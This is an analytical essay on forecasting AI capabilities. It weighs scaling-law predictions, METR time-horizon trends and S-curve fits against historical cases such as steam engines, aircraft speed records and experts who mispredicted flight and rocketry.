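Engineers often make progress without a theory. In 2017, after the researcher Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy, LeCun replied that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. His examples included the telescope, the airplane and the steam engine.

The history of the steam engine supports him. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water from a mine by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his analysis of heat engines in 1824. Quanta Magazine (2021) describes the laws of thermodynamics as the product of a long, confusing period of experimentation that began with these machines. Engineers also measured their progress. From 1811, Cornish mines published monthly figures for how much water each engine raised per bushel of coal, and the average more than doubled in about 25 years.

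Thomas Krendl Gilbert objected in VentureBeat to LeCun's comparison. He said that earlier engineers built on natural science whose mechanisms they understood, so someone designing a dam knows what it takes to build one of any size. That is fair for modern dams but not for early steam engines, since even Carnot reasoned about heat as if it were a fluid.

The builders of steam engines had no way to know how much improvement was left until thermodynamics supplied a formula for the limit. The largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature), measured from absolute zero. With a boiler at 150 °C and a condenser at 40 °C, the limit is 26%. Anyone who had extended the rising Cornish figures would eventually have predicted an impossible engine. Engineers also learned from the formula that hotter steam would raise the limit.

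LeCun is therefore right that engineers can keep improving a machine they don't understand, and Evans is right that they can't say how far the improvement will go. Whether the lack of a theory matters depends on the goal. Each small improvement to a steam engine saves coal, but a moon rocket that is even slightly too slow falls back to Earth. AI models have been useful long before reaching human level, so developers can pay for the next one without knowing how far they are from human-level AI, although anyone forecasting human-level AI does need to know this.

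Evans anticipated LeCun's reply. He accepts that AI may be at an empirical stage, as physics was in Galileo's time, before Newton, but says we still can't plot people and ChatGPT on one chart and see when the lines will meet. METR's time horizons partly address his objection, at least for software, because they rate models by how long people take to do the tasks the models can complete, but no particular task length marks human-level AI.

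### Predicting test scores from compute

Researchers can now predict loss very well. *Skaling* (2026) fits a formula to training runs that used little compute and uses it to predict the loss of 112 runs that used more, with an average error of 0.6%. Scores on tests of ability are harder to predict.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with scale on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others it jumped suddenly, got worse, went up and down, or showed no clear trend. Small changes in the setup also affected the trend. A test of common sense gave an irregular pattern in one study and a clean scaling law in another.

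Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got better results at Apple by keeping the training recipe fixed. They used a simple formula in which the negative logarithm of accuracy falls as a power of compute. They fitted it to smaller models, then predicted how models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute would score on twelve tests. The average error was 2 percentage points. It was half a point on a set of science questions and 5.6 points on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math.

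An error of 2 points is impressive, but 6.7 times the compute is a small increase in a field where a new generation of models has often used 70 times as much as the last. Krajewski and colleagues also left models that scored less than 5 points above chance out of their fits, because those results were too noisy. Their formula can therefore extrapolate the progress of an ability that models already show, but it can't predict when a missing one will appear.

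Forecasts across larger gaps in compute have sometimes worked. Krajewski and colleagues recount that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average performance on a programming test from models with a thousandth of its compute, although results on individual problems didn't always improve with scale. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports that, for the models and test it examines, forecasts were reliable only when the largest model used to make them had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute.

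Another approach is to estimate how well the best models do with a given amount of compute. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected results for about 7,000 models and estimated the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of compute. They checked whether lines fitted to older models held for newer ones. On four of six tests, the lines held to within 2 percentage points in the share of models below them. In mathematics, newer models kept beating the old line because developers had found better ways to train them. The checks covered only amounts of compute that older models had already used, so they show that the relationship is fairly stable over time, but not whether it extends to much larger models.

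### What would narrow the gap

Part of the missing theory may be simpler than it looks. Lourie, Cho and colleagues build on a 2025 finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities whenever they have the same loss, even if they differ in size and design. Researchers can already predict loss. If that finding holds widely, they lack only a way to predict what abilities a model would have at a loss that no model has reached. At present they have to train the model to find out.

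A developer could test such a translation publicly. Before training a model with 100 times the compute of its predecessors, it would publish predicted scores, with margins of error, on tasks that existing models fail completely. Outsiders would choose the tasks and grade the results. Several successes in a row would show that developers can predict a model's abilities before training it, roughly as engineers use the rocket equation to predict a rocket's change in speed before launch.

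Researchers would also need to know the equivalent of the distance to the Moon, which is how well an AI must perform to match people. They could set a target score for each task by having skilled people take the same tests as the AI, but they would still have to agree on which tasks count.

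## Aircraft speed records and the end of rapid improvement

People who expect AI progress to level off often compare it with aircraft, whose top speed rose for about seventy years and then stopped rising. In his 2014 talk *Web Design: The First 100 Years*, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski imagines a Boeing engineer in 1965 who was born around the time of the first powered flights. In the engineer's lifetime, airliners had gone from 170 km/h in the 1920s to nearly 1,000 km/h with the Boeing 707, and Boeing was designing one for 2,900 km/h. The engineer would have expected routine supersonic travel by 2014. Instead, the newest airliner that year, the Boeing 787, flew slightly slower than the 707.

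The history of aircraft speed records shows that a long period of rapid improvement can end while the people working on it expect it to continue. It supports the claim that AI's rapid improvement will end someday, which few people deny, but it doesn't show when.

### Seventy years of records

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | Wright Flyer | piston and propeller | about 50 |
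| 1913 | Deperdussin racer | piston and propeller | 204 |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | piston and propeller | 755 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | jet | 976 |
| 1947 | Bell X-1 | rocket | about 1,130 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | jet | 1,822 |
| 1967 | X-15 | rocket | 7,274 |
| 1976 | SR-71 | jet | 3,530 |

Rocket planes belong in a separate class. The X-15 was carried into the air and released by a bomber, and its rocket burned for only a couple of minutes. The SR-71 took off from a runway and could cruise at more than three times the speed of sound. Cegłowski says that the SR-71 "still holds all the speed records", which is wrong if the X-15 counts, because the X-15 flew faster.

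Scott Alexander's reply to the levelling-off argument, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), contains a different mistake. He attributes the last record to ramjets, engines that compress air using only the aircraft's forward motion, and says they reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h. But the SR-71, which set that record, had turbojets, which compress air with spinning blades. People often liken its engines to ramjets because, at high speed, they sent some of the air around the later blades and straight to the afterburner. Ramjets can also fly faster than 3,500 km/h. In 2004 NASA's unmanned X-43A flew at more than nine times the speed of sound with a scramjet, a kind of ramjet.

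Alexander is right about the larger pattern, in which one type of engine levelled off and another took over. The tips of a propeller approach the speed of sound before the aircraft does, and the propeller then wastes much of its power. The piston-engine speed record set in 1939 stood for thirty years, and by 1989 the record had risen only to 850 km/h. Someone who studied propeller aircraft in 1939 could have correctly predicted that they would not get much faster, but the same prediction about all aircraft would have been wrong within six years.

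### Why aircraft stopped getting faster

Heating made each further gain in speed harder to achieve. Air heats up when a fast aircraft brings it to a stop, and the increase in temperature is proportional to the square of the speed. At cruising altitude, where the air is about −56 °C, the increase is roughly 43 °C times the square of the Mach number (speed as a multiple of the speed of sound). At Mach 2, the air at the nose reaches about 120 °C, which aluminum can withstand. At Mach 3.2, it reaches about 390 °C, and the builders of the SR-71 had to use titanium. On the X-15's record flight, at Mach 6.7, the heat burned through the mount of a dummy engine under the tail, and the dummy fell off.

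The X-15 flew twice as fast as the SR-71, so heat alone does not explain why the jet record stopped at 3,530 km/h. Air forces had less and less use for extra speed because satellites could take photographs and missiles could hit fast aircraft.

Physics was even less of a limit for airliners. Concorde carried passengers at Mach 2 from 1976 to 2003. On an Atlantic crossing, it burned roughly as much fuel as a Boeing 747 carrying about four times as many people. Its sonic boom was another problem. Cegłowski recounts that the US Air Force flew supersonic aircraft over Oklahoma City for six months and confirmed that the noise bothered people. Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service.

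Passengers also gain less from each increase in speed. Doubling an airliner's speed from 500 to 1,000 km/h cuts a 6,000-kilometer flight from 12 hours to 6, but doubling it again saves only three more hours, while the cost of going faster keeps rising. Cegłowski argues that airliners stopped getting faster because existing ones were "good enough".

If AI follows aircraft, it could level off because nobody wants to pay for more capable models, even though developers know how to build them. That would happen only once extra ability is worth little, and AI doesn't seem to be near that point. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organization's standard for an employee. A customer who needs an employee's work therefore has a reason to pay for a better model.

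### What kept improving

Speed is only one measure of air travel. Lemire (2015), replying to Cegłowski in *We need to go beyond the web*, says that airfares fell by about half in real terms over a few decades, although fuel costs and taxes rose. Airlines carried about 300 million passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019. Safety improved even more. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, calculates that a passenger's risk of dying on a flight fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22.

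Aircraft stopped getting faster around 1970, but after that flying became much safer and many more people could afford to fly. AI could develop similarly, with the best models levelling off while good ones become cheap and reliable. This would still change the world a great deal, but it would disappoint anyone who expected human-level AI. Forecasters who predict that AI will level off therefore have to specify which measure will stop rising.

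Cegłowski applied the aircraft story to computing before language models existed. Chip clock speeds had stalled around 2005 because faster chips ran too hot. He predicted that chipmakers would stop pursuing very high performance, since phones and laptops were already good enough for most people. He said Intel could probably build a 20 GHz processor, just as Boeing could build a Mach 3 airliner, but it wouldn't. He also made a "shocking prediction" that the internet of 2060 would look recognizably the same as that of 2014.

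He was right about clock speeds, and 2060 is still far away, but he was wrong about demand. AI developers now buy as much computing power as they can afford. They get it by running huge numbers of chips together, so the slow growth in clock speeds didn't stop them. Demand for airliner speed stayed low because people had no important new use for it, whereas AI became an important new use for computing power within a few years of his talk.

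### Why early data can't locate a ceiling

The simplest S-curve, called the logistic curve, has this formula:

y = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, t is the time and m is the moment at which the curve reaches half of K. Long before m, the curve is almost identical to the exponential K × e^(r(t − m)). The ratio between them depends only on how much of the ceiling the S-curve has already reached:

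exponential ÷ S-curve = 1 ÷ (1 − y/K)

| Share of ceiling reached | Exponential is higher by | Growth rate, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 99% |
| 5% | 5% | 95% |
| 20% | 25% | 80% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 80% | 400% | 20% |

In early 2025, for example, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about an hour. If time horizons had a ceiling of 20 hours, that model would have been at 5% of it, and the S-curve would have been only about 5% below the exponential. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the model's true time horizon could have been anywhere from 32 to 106 minutes, a range too wide for anyone to have detected a 5% difference.

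Signs of a slowdown also appear late. A quantity that starts out doubling every four months goes from 5% of its ceiling to 50% in about 17 months. Models have since passed 20 hours, which rules out a ceiling at that length, but a ceiling of 500 hours would be as hard to detect now as one of 20 hours was in early 2025.

A statistical analysis of METR's data, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reaches the same conclusion. It compares four reasonable models of progress that fit the measurements about equally well but give very different forecasts.

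### The Wharton study

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that AI might already be levelling off. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on June 6, 2025.

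The second model calculates ability by multiplying the base model's ability by its reasoning ability, which developers began training models for in 2024. Each follows its own S-curve. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so a new technology can keep the total growing fast while an older one flattens. In the fitted model, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, and then levels off unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

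The S-curve fits the data more closely than METR's exponential, but the comparison is lopsided, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. METR fits the logarithm of the time horizon, which gives a 10% error the same weight for every model. The Wharton S-curve minimizes squared errors in the time horizon itself. A 10% error for GPT-5 is about 14 minutes, while GPT-2's entire time horizon was a few seconds, so the last few models largely determine the curve. The S-curve also has more adjustable parameters than the exponential, and the researchers tested it only on the data they used to fit it.

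The simple S-curve soon failed. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, and the best models of mid-2025 had time horizons of 90 to 110 minutes, so the curve implied a ceiling of between three and four hours. In December 2025, METR had already estimated nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models, and it later estimated about 12 hours for the next version, Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warns against taking the 12-hour figure literally because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the lower bound is above the implied ceiling.

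Alexander gives the study first place in his "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame". Second place goes to the International Energy Agency's repeated forecasts that growth in solar power was about to level off, and third to United Nations forecasts that the fall in birth rates would slow. In all three cases, people announced the end of a trend too early. Alexander chose the cases because they were wrong, so they don't show how often this happens.

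The Wharton researchers had said they were not offering a rigorous forecast and only wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. Their curve's failure doesn't refute that point, since an S-curve with a much higher ceiling would also fit the newer data. However, the version for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML is titled *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a bolder claim that the data do not support.

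### METR's figures for November 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. The best public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours, roughly three and a half working days, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. So time horizons did not level off after July 2026, when the Wharton model had predicted they would.

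METR needed new tasks because its old ones had become too easy. Since May, it had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 and still couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. A test with too few hard tasks can make progress seem to have stopped, because scores stop rising when no harder tasks are left.

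Changing the tasks makes old and new figures hard to compare. The rise from about 12 hours in February to 27 in November would imply a doubling time of nearly eight months, a sharp slowdown, but the 12-hour estimate came from the old tasks and could have been off by a factor of two or more. When METR revised its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though most of the models were the same.

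The human times are another weak point. In the January set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that most of the times in the November set are also estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would affect the doubling time.

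METR also included a few tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. This is an improvement, but there are too few such tasks to estimate its rate.

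Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks METR's chart greatly exaggerates what AI can do in practice. He uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. At 80% reliability, he finds time horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. OpenAI's time horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October than expected from the chart.

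This is good evidence that benchmark results don't carry over directly to messy work. It is weaker evidence of a slowdown, because employees choose what to ask for. If they give better models harder and vaguer assignments, the success rate can stay flat while the models improve. A fair comparison would use the same assignments for every model.

### Alexander's rule of thumb

Alexander agrees that the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what drives it. An engineer can calculate how hot an aircraft will get, and an economist can judge whether anyone will pay for it. For people who think AI is too mysterious for this, he falls back on Lindy's law, which he also applies to new discoveries. Under this rule, a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has.

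The rule follows from assuming that we are looking at the trend at a random point in its life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A trend that has lasted t years will continue for at least s more if that share is no greater than t ÷ (t + s), and the probability of this is also t ÷ (t + s). So:

chance of ending within s years = 1 − t ÷ (t + s)

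Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, seven years before he wrote. That gives a 22% chance (1 − 7/9) that the trend ends within two more years and a 50% chance that it lasts at least another seven. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about 100-fold in two years, from 27 hours to more than a year of full-time work.

The answer depends heavily on the starting date, which Alexander calls somewhat arbitrary.

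| Start of the trend | Years by May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 11% |
| The transformer, 2017 | 9 | 18% |
| Alexander's choice, 2019 | 7 | 22% |
| Faster growth in time horizons, start of 2024 | 2.4 | 45% |
| First reasoning model, September 2024 | 1.7 | 54% |

The later dates are at least as reasonable as 2019. Alexander says the rule predicts when a trend will change shape, and the trend in time horizons already has. By METR's January estimates, time horizons doubled every 196 days over the whole period since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. If the count restarts in 2024, the chance of another change within two years is about twice Alexander's figure. But the last change was an acceleration, and the rule doesn't predict whether the next one will be too.

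Aircraft speed records are a useful test of the rule. Just before the X-15's record flight in October 1967, top speeds had been rising for almost 64 years, so the rule would have put the chance of the trend ending within two years at about 3%. Yet no airplane has carried a pilot faster under its own power since. One failure doesn't refute a rule about probabilities, especially since people remember this case because the trend ended. But engineers in 1967 knew about the heat and cost of faster flight and the lack of customers for it, and they could have made a much better forecast than the rule.

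The rule also assumes that we are observing the trend at a random moment, which is doubtful. People usually start arguing about a trend once it has become famous, which may be late in its life. The rule is a reasonable reply to someone who is certain that AI will level off next year and can't explain why, but it is a poor basis for a precise forecast.

### What would indicate a ceiling

The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* does give a mechanism for the slowdown it forecasts. It attributes the recent pace to reinforcement learning, which started as a tiny share of developers' computing budgets and so could grow very quickly. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget, so the post predicts a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027. METR's figure for November 2026 was still about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had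 not appeared by then.

The history of aircraft suggests looking at costs as well as results. If time horizons grew more slowly because companies had stopped buying more chips, money or demand would be limiting AI, as it did Concorde. If companies kept buying chips but each tenfold increase in compute brought a smaller gain than the last, the limit would be in the methods. A chart of results over time can't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers would also have to plot results against compute.

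They would also have to check whether research itself was bringing smaller returns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for this inside the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no strong diminishing returns. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

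In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the doubled pace rules out the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would stop extra research effort from helping much. He still thinks it plausible that such a shortage will slow progress later.

A slowdown on one test would be weak evidence of a broader slowdown in AI progress, because a test can easily run out of hard tasks. The evidence would be much stronger if gains per unit of compute and research effort fell on several measures at once, including long software projects, judgment tasks and a fixed set of real assignments. The tests would need tasks that are far too hard for the best model, and researchers would need to measure how long the tasks take people instead of estimating it.

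Even an end to rapid improvement might show only that one method has reached its limit. The speed record for piston-engine aircraft had almost peaked by April 1939, and the first jet aircraft flew four months later.

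## Experts who wrongly dismissed flight and rockets

Boeing's engineers expected too much of aviation in the 1960s. Sixty years earlier, several prominent people had expected too little, and their mistakes are now the basis of an argument about AI:

1. Experts confidently dismissed flight and space rockets.
2. They were wrong, in some cases only weeks before the first flight.
3. Experts who doubt that AI will reach human level are no more reliable.

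Some people cite these mistakes to argue that doubts about AI progress deserve little weight. Evans calls this reasoning one of the most basic fallacies in predicting technology, although he thinks past mistakes should make people hesitate. The stories are also more complicated than they usually sound.

### Simon Newcomb's proof

Simon Newcomb was one of the most famous American astronomers of his day. According to *They Wouldn't Believe*, his article on flight appeared in *The Independent* on October 22, 1903, less than two months before the Wright brothers flew at Kitty Hawk. He reprinted it as "The Outlook for the Flying-Machine" in his 1906 collection *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*.

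Newcomb first addressed the argument that birds show people can fly too. He pointed out that a bird is a complete flying machine with its own brain, whereas an airplane has to carry a person, who weighs more than any flying bird. He concluded, "The example of the bird does not prove that man can fly." He was right about that, because a condor's flight shows only that something as heavy as a condor can fly.

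Newcomb's main objection was about size. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice as much. He thought that a machine small enough for a watch case might carry a button around a room, but that larger copies would eventually be too heavy to lift themselves.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the larger machine flies no faster. Lift grows with the square of speed, so a machine of twice the size can support itself by flying √2 times as fast. That takes about 41% more engine power per pound, which makes flight harder but not impossible. Newcomb acknowledged in the same essay that a wing can carry any weight if it moves fast enough, but he couldn't see how anyone would land a machine that falls when it stops.

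Newcomb also limited his rule to machines built on the same model. He agreed with Alexander Graham Bell's point that designers could escape it by changing the model. So the rule was a fair warning to Langley, who had simply enlarged his small aircraft, but not much of an obstacle to the Wrights.

Newcomb argued that known materials, machinery and forces could not make a practical machine for flying people long distances, and he considered this as well demonstrated as any physical fact can be. He did not rule out human flight altogether. He thought the twentieth century might discover new forces that would carry people between continents faster than any bird. With existing knowledge, he put more hope in airships at least 200 feet across, and airships did offer regular passenger flights across the Atlantic before airplanes did.

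In October 1905 the Wrights flew 24 miles with wood, cloth, wire and a gasoline engine. All of these were familiar in 1903, but Newcomb considered only steam and electric power. His claim was narrower than the legend but still wrong, and he made it with great confidence. According to *They Wouldn't Believe*, scientists like him were to blame for how few Americans believed the first reports of the Wrights' flights.

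His more interesting mistake was to claim that people almost never solve a problem that defeated their predecessors unless they discover something their predecessors had no conception of. Critics who say that human-level AI needs an unknown breakthrough rely on a similar rule. Flight is a counterexample, because the Wrights succeeded through careful measurement and design, without discovering any new force of nature.

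### Two editorials in the *New York Times*

Langley's Aerodrome first fell into the Potomac on October 7, 1903. Two days later the *New York Times* published "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly", which the forum user AernaLingus has transcribed in full. Much of it mocks Langley, but it also makes an argument by analogy with evolution. The unnamed writer supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings would need a thousand years to become a good flier, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. The writer thought that a living creature helps the process along by trying to fly, while a machine is passive matter, so mathematicians and mechanics might need between one million and ten million years to build one that flies.

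The Wright brothers flew 69 days after a 1903 New York Times editorial suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years to develop. The editorial used evolution as a kind of biological anchor, multiplying the time a bird needed to evolve flight by a thousand without explaining why. The starting figures were also guesses, so the estimate was worthless even before the Wrights refuted it.

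*In 1920 The New York Times Didn't Understand Vacuums* reprints the 1920 editorial about Robert Goddard, who had calculated how heavy a rocket would have to be at launch to send one pound out of Earth's gravity. According to Gruntman's *Robert H. Goddard Story*, Goddard also wondered how to prove that a rocket had gone so far, and suggested hitting the dark face of the new moon with flash powder and watching through a powerful telescope.

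In 1920, the *Times* called Robert Goddard's rocket "practicable, and therefore promising" for exploring the upper atmosphere, but insisted that a rocket would get no thrust in space because it would have no air to push against. This was wrong, because a rocket pushes against its own exhaust, which follows from a law Newton published in 1687. The editorial did concede that a rocket "may reach the moon" if it left the atmosphere fast enough. The *Times* printed a correction on July 17, 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way. Gruntman complains that the correction makes it sound as if scientists had settled whether rockets work in a vacuum only after 1920.

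In both editorials, a journalist mocked an expert who was trying to build a new technology, so neither is an example of an expert dismissing one. Langley ran the Smithsonian, and Goddard was a physics professor whose paper the Smithsonian had published. If anything, the 1920 episode is a reason to believe the specialist.

### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

Wilbur Wright was certainly an expert. In the summer of 1901, he and Orville tested a glider that produced much less lift than they had calculated and flew 389 feet at best. *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes Wilbur's account, in which he predicted that people would fly someday but that it would "not be within our lifetime". Orville remembered the remark as "Not within a thousand years would man ever fly." The usual figure of fifty years comes from a speech Wilbur gave in Paris in November 1908, reproduced in *Great Aviation Quotes*. He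 confessed that he had told Orville people would not fly for that long, and said the mistake had put him off making predictions ever since.

Wilbur was 34 in 1901, so "our lifetime" and fifty years mean about the same. In both versions he assumed that flight was possible and doubted only that it would come soon. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission recounts that the brothers were almost ready to give up aeronautics at the time, and that an invitation to address a society of engineers in Chicago kept them going. Wilbur's estimate was badly wrong, since the first flight came two years later, but by around Christmas 1902, when the brothers started on their engine, he was acting as if he expected to fly soon.

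### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Yudkowsky cites Wilbur's remark in his October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The title refers to an experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks fire alarms work because they make it socially acceptable to leave. He doesn't expect everyone to get a comparable signal that human-level AI is near.

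He claims that major inventions have often seemed decades away five years before they appeared, even to the people who went on to build them. He cites Wilbur and the physicist Enrico Fermi as examples. In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first one.

Yudkowsky argues that "I don't see how to do it" feels the same two years before a breakthrough as it does fifty years before, so a confident statement that something is far off tells us little about when it will happen. He points out that people also said flight was decades away when it really was. His argument is much better than the popular one, which concludes that doubters are usually wrong.

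One of the essay's readers illustrated the point with a 20-sided die. Someone who keeps rolling until a 1 comes up should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the last one. If an invention has a 2% chance of arriving each year, the expected wait is likewise fifty years until it arrives. The chance that it comes within two years is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. If 25 careful people each said "fifty years" about a different invention of this kind, about one of them would look foolish two years later, and we would remember that one. Fermi's forecast may have been reasonable too, since someone who is 90% sure should be wrong one time in ten.

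Yudkowsky has other reasons for distrusting predictions that a technology is far off. He argues that the people with the best ideas determine when an invention arrives, while everyone else judges from ordinary knowledge, and that researchers also judge by how hard their work feels with today's tools. He asked how far back one would have to go for a single graduate student to reproduce, in a week, anything the whole field could then do with neural networks. The most common answer was five years.

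At one conference, a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that human-level AI was very far off. Yudkowsky then asked them for the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named Winograd schemas, sentences containing a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. Programs then got 50% to 60% of these right, and the researcher was confident that they would not reach 80% or 90% within two years.

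A result of up to 70% appeared within months, but programs were still at about 70% when the two years ran out. They reached 90% later in 2019, so the researcher was only narrowly right. This fits Yudkowsky's view that confident forecasts are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead.

Yudkowsky also cites a survey of 352 researchers who had presented at two machine learning conferences in 2015. Some were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Others were asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, which sounds like almost the same question, and they answered 121 years. Yudkowsky takes the gap as a sign that the researchers were giving the answers expected of them. A reader offered a more ordinary explanation: the second group had just answered questions about several particular occupations, and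 may have put "all occupations" later to stay consistent. Either way, forecasts that shift by 77 years depending on how the question is asked are weak evidence about when automation will happen.

### Forecasts that were too hopeful

Overly optimistic predictions are just as easy to find. From 1946 to 1961, the United States spent about $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber. One aircraft made 47 flights with a working reactor on board, but the reactor never powered its engines. In 1940 Henry Ford promised that a combination of airplane and car was coming. The engineer Moulton Taylor got a flying car approved in 1956, but only about half a dozen were ever built. Shortly after the first Moon landing, a White House task group proposed a base on the Moon and a landing on Mars in the 1980s. Predictions about fusion power have also been too optimistic.

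Plenty of predictions about AI have been too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Evans quotes a 1970 prediction, attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. It appeared in a *Life* magazine article, and Minsky maintained that he had been misquoted.

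Most of these people knew their subjects well. Anyone who thinks Newcomb's mistake discredits doubts about AI has to explain why Simon's mistake doesn't also discredit optimism about it.

### Why a list of mistakes proves little

Lists of inventions that experts wrongly dismissed suffer from selection bias. They leave out the dismissed inventions that never worked, because few people remember who doubted a failed machine. Suppose that 100 technologies will eventually work and 100 never will, and that experts dismiss 60% of the first group and 90% of the second. The list would include the 60 dismissed technologies that worked and omit the 90 that didn't.

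| | Will work | Will never work | Share that will work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts dismiss it | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Experts don't dismiss it | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| All technologies | 100 | 100 | 50% |

These experts have an embarrassing record, because they dismissed most of the inventions that succeeded, 60 in all. Their opinion is still worth having, because a technology they dismiss has a 40% chance of working, compared with 80% for one they don't.

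Experts' doubts would be worthless only if they dismissed good and bad ideas equally often. In that case, a dismissed technology would have the same 50% chance of working as any other. Stories about Newcomb and Fermi can't establish this, however many there are, because they are all about technologies that worked.

How much an expert's dismissal should lower someone's confidence also depends on how confident they were to begin with. With the same experts, a person who starts out 90% confident that something will work should drop only to about 86%. The existence of brains is a good reason to start with high confidence that human-level AI is possible, so an expert who calls it impossible shouldn't change many minds. But most doubts about AI today are about when it will arrive or whether particular methods will work, and the existence of brains doesn't address those doubts.

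### How often technology jumps

Experts' surprise would be more excusable if technology often advanced in sudden leaps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (AI Impacts, 2020) looked for such leaps in 37 technological trends and measured each leap by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equaled. Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and another five brought between ten and a hundred years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* lists 63 events, including less clear cases.

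AI Impacts (2015) tracked how fast a military payload could cross the Atlantic and found sudden jumps with both airplanes and rockets. The bomber that made the first nonstop flight in 1919 averaged 106 knots, a gain equal to 351 years of earlier progress. The R-7, a Soviet missile of 1957, could reach about 10,000 knots, a gain equal to roughly another 500 years. But the crossing came 16 years after Kitty Hawk, and the missile came 31 years after Goddard's first liquid-fueled rocket, so anyone following either technology had more than a decade of warning.

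AI Impacts mostly investigated cases that looked likely to be sudden, so jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole than in its sample. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the work to argue that large jumps are rare wherever many people are trying hard to improve something. Progress in such fields combines advances on many smaller problems, so a leap in one of them adds little to the total, and researchers tend to find the easy insights early. The paper allows that a big enough paradigm change might be an exception.

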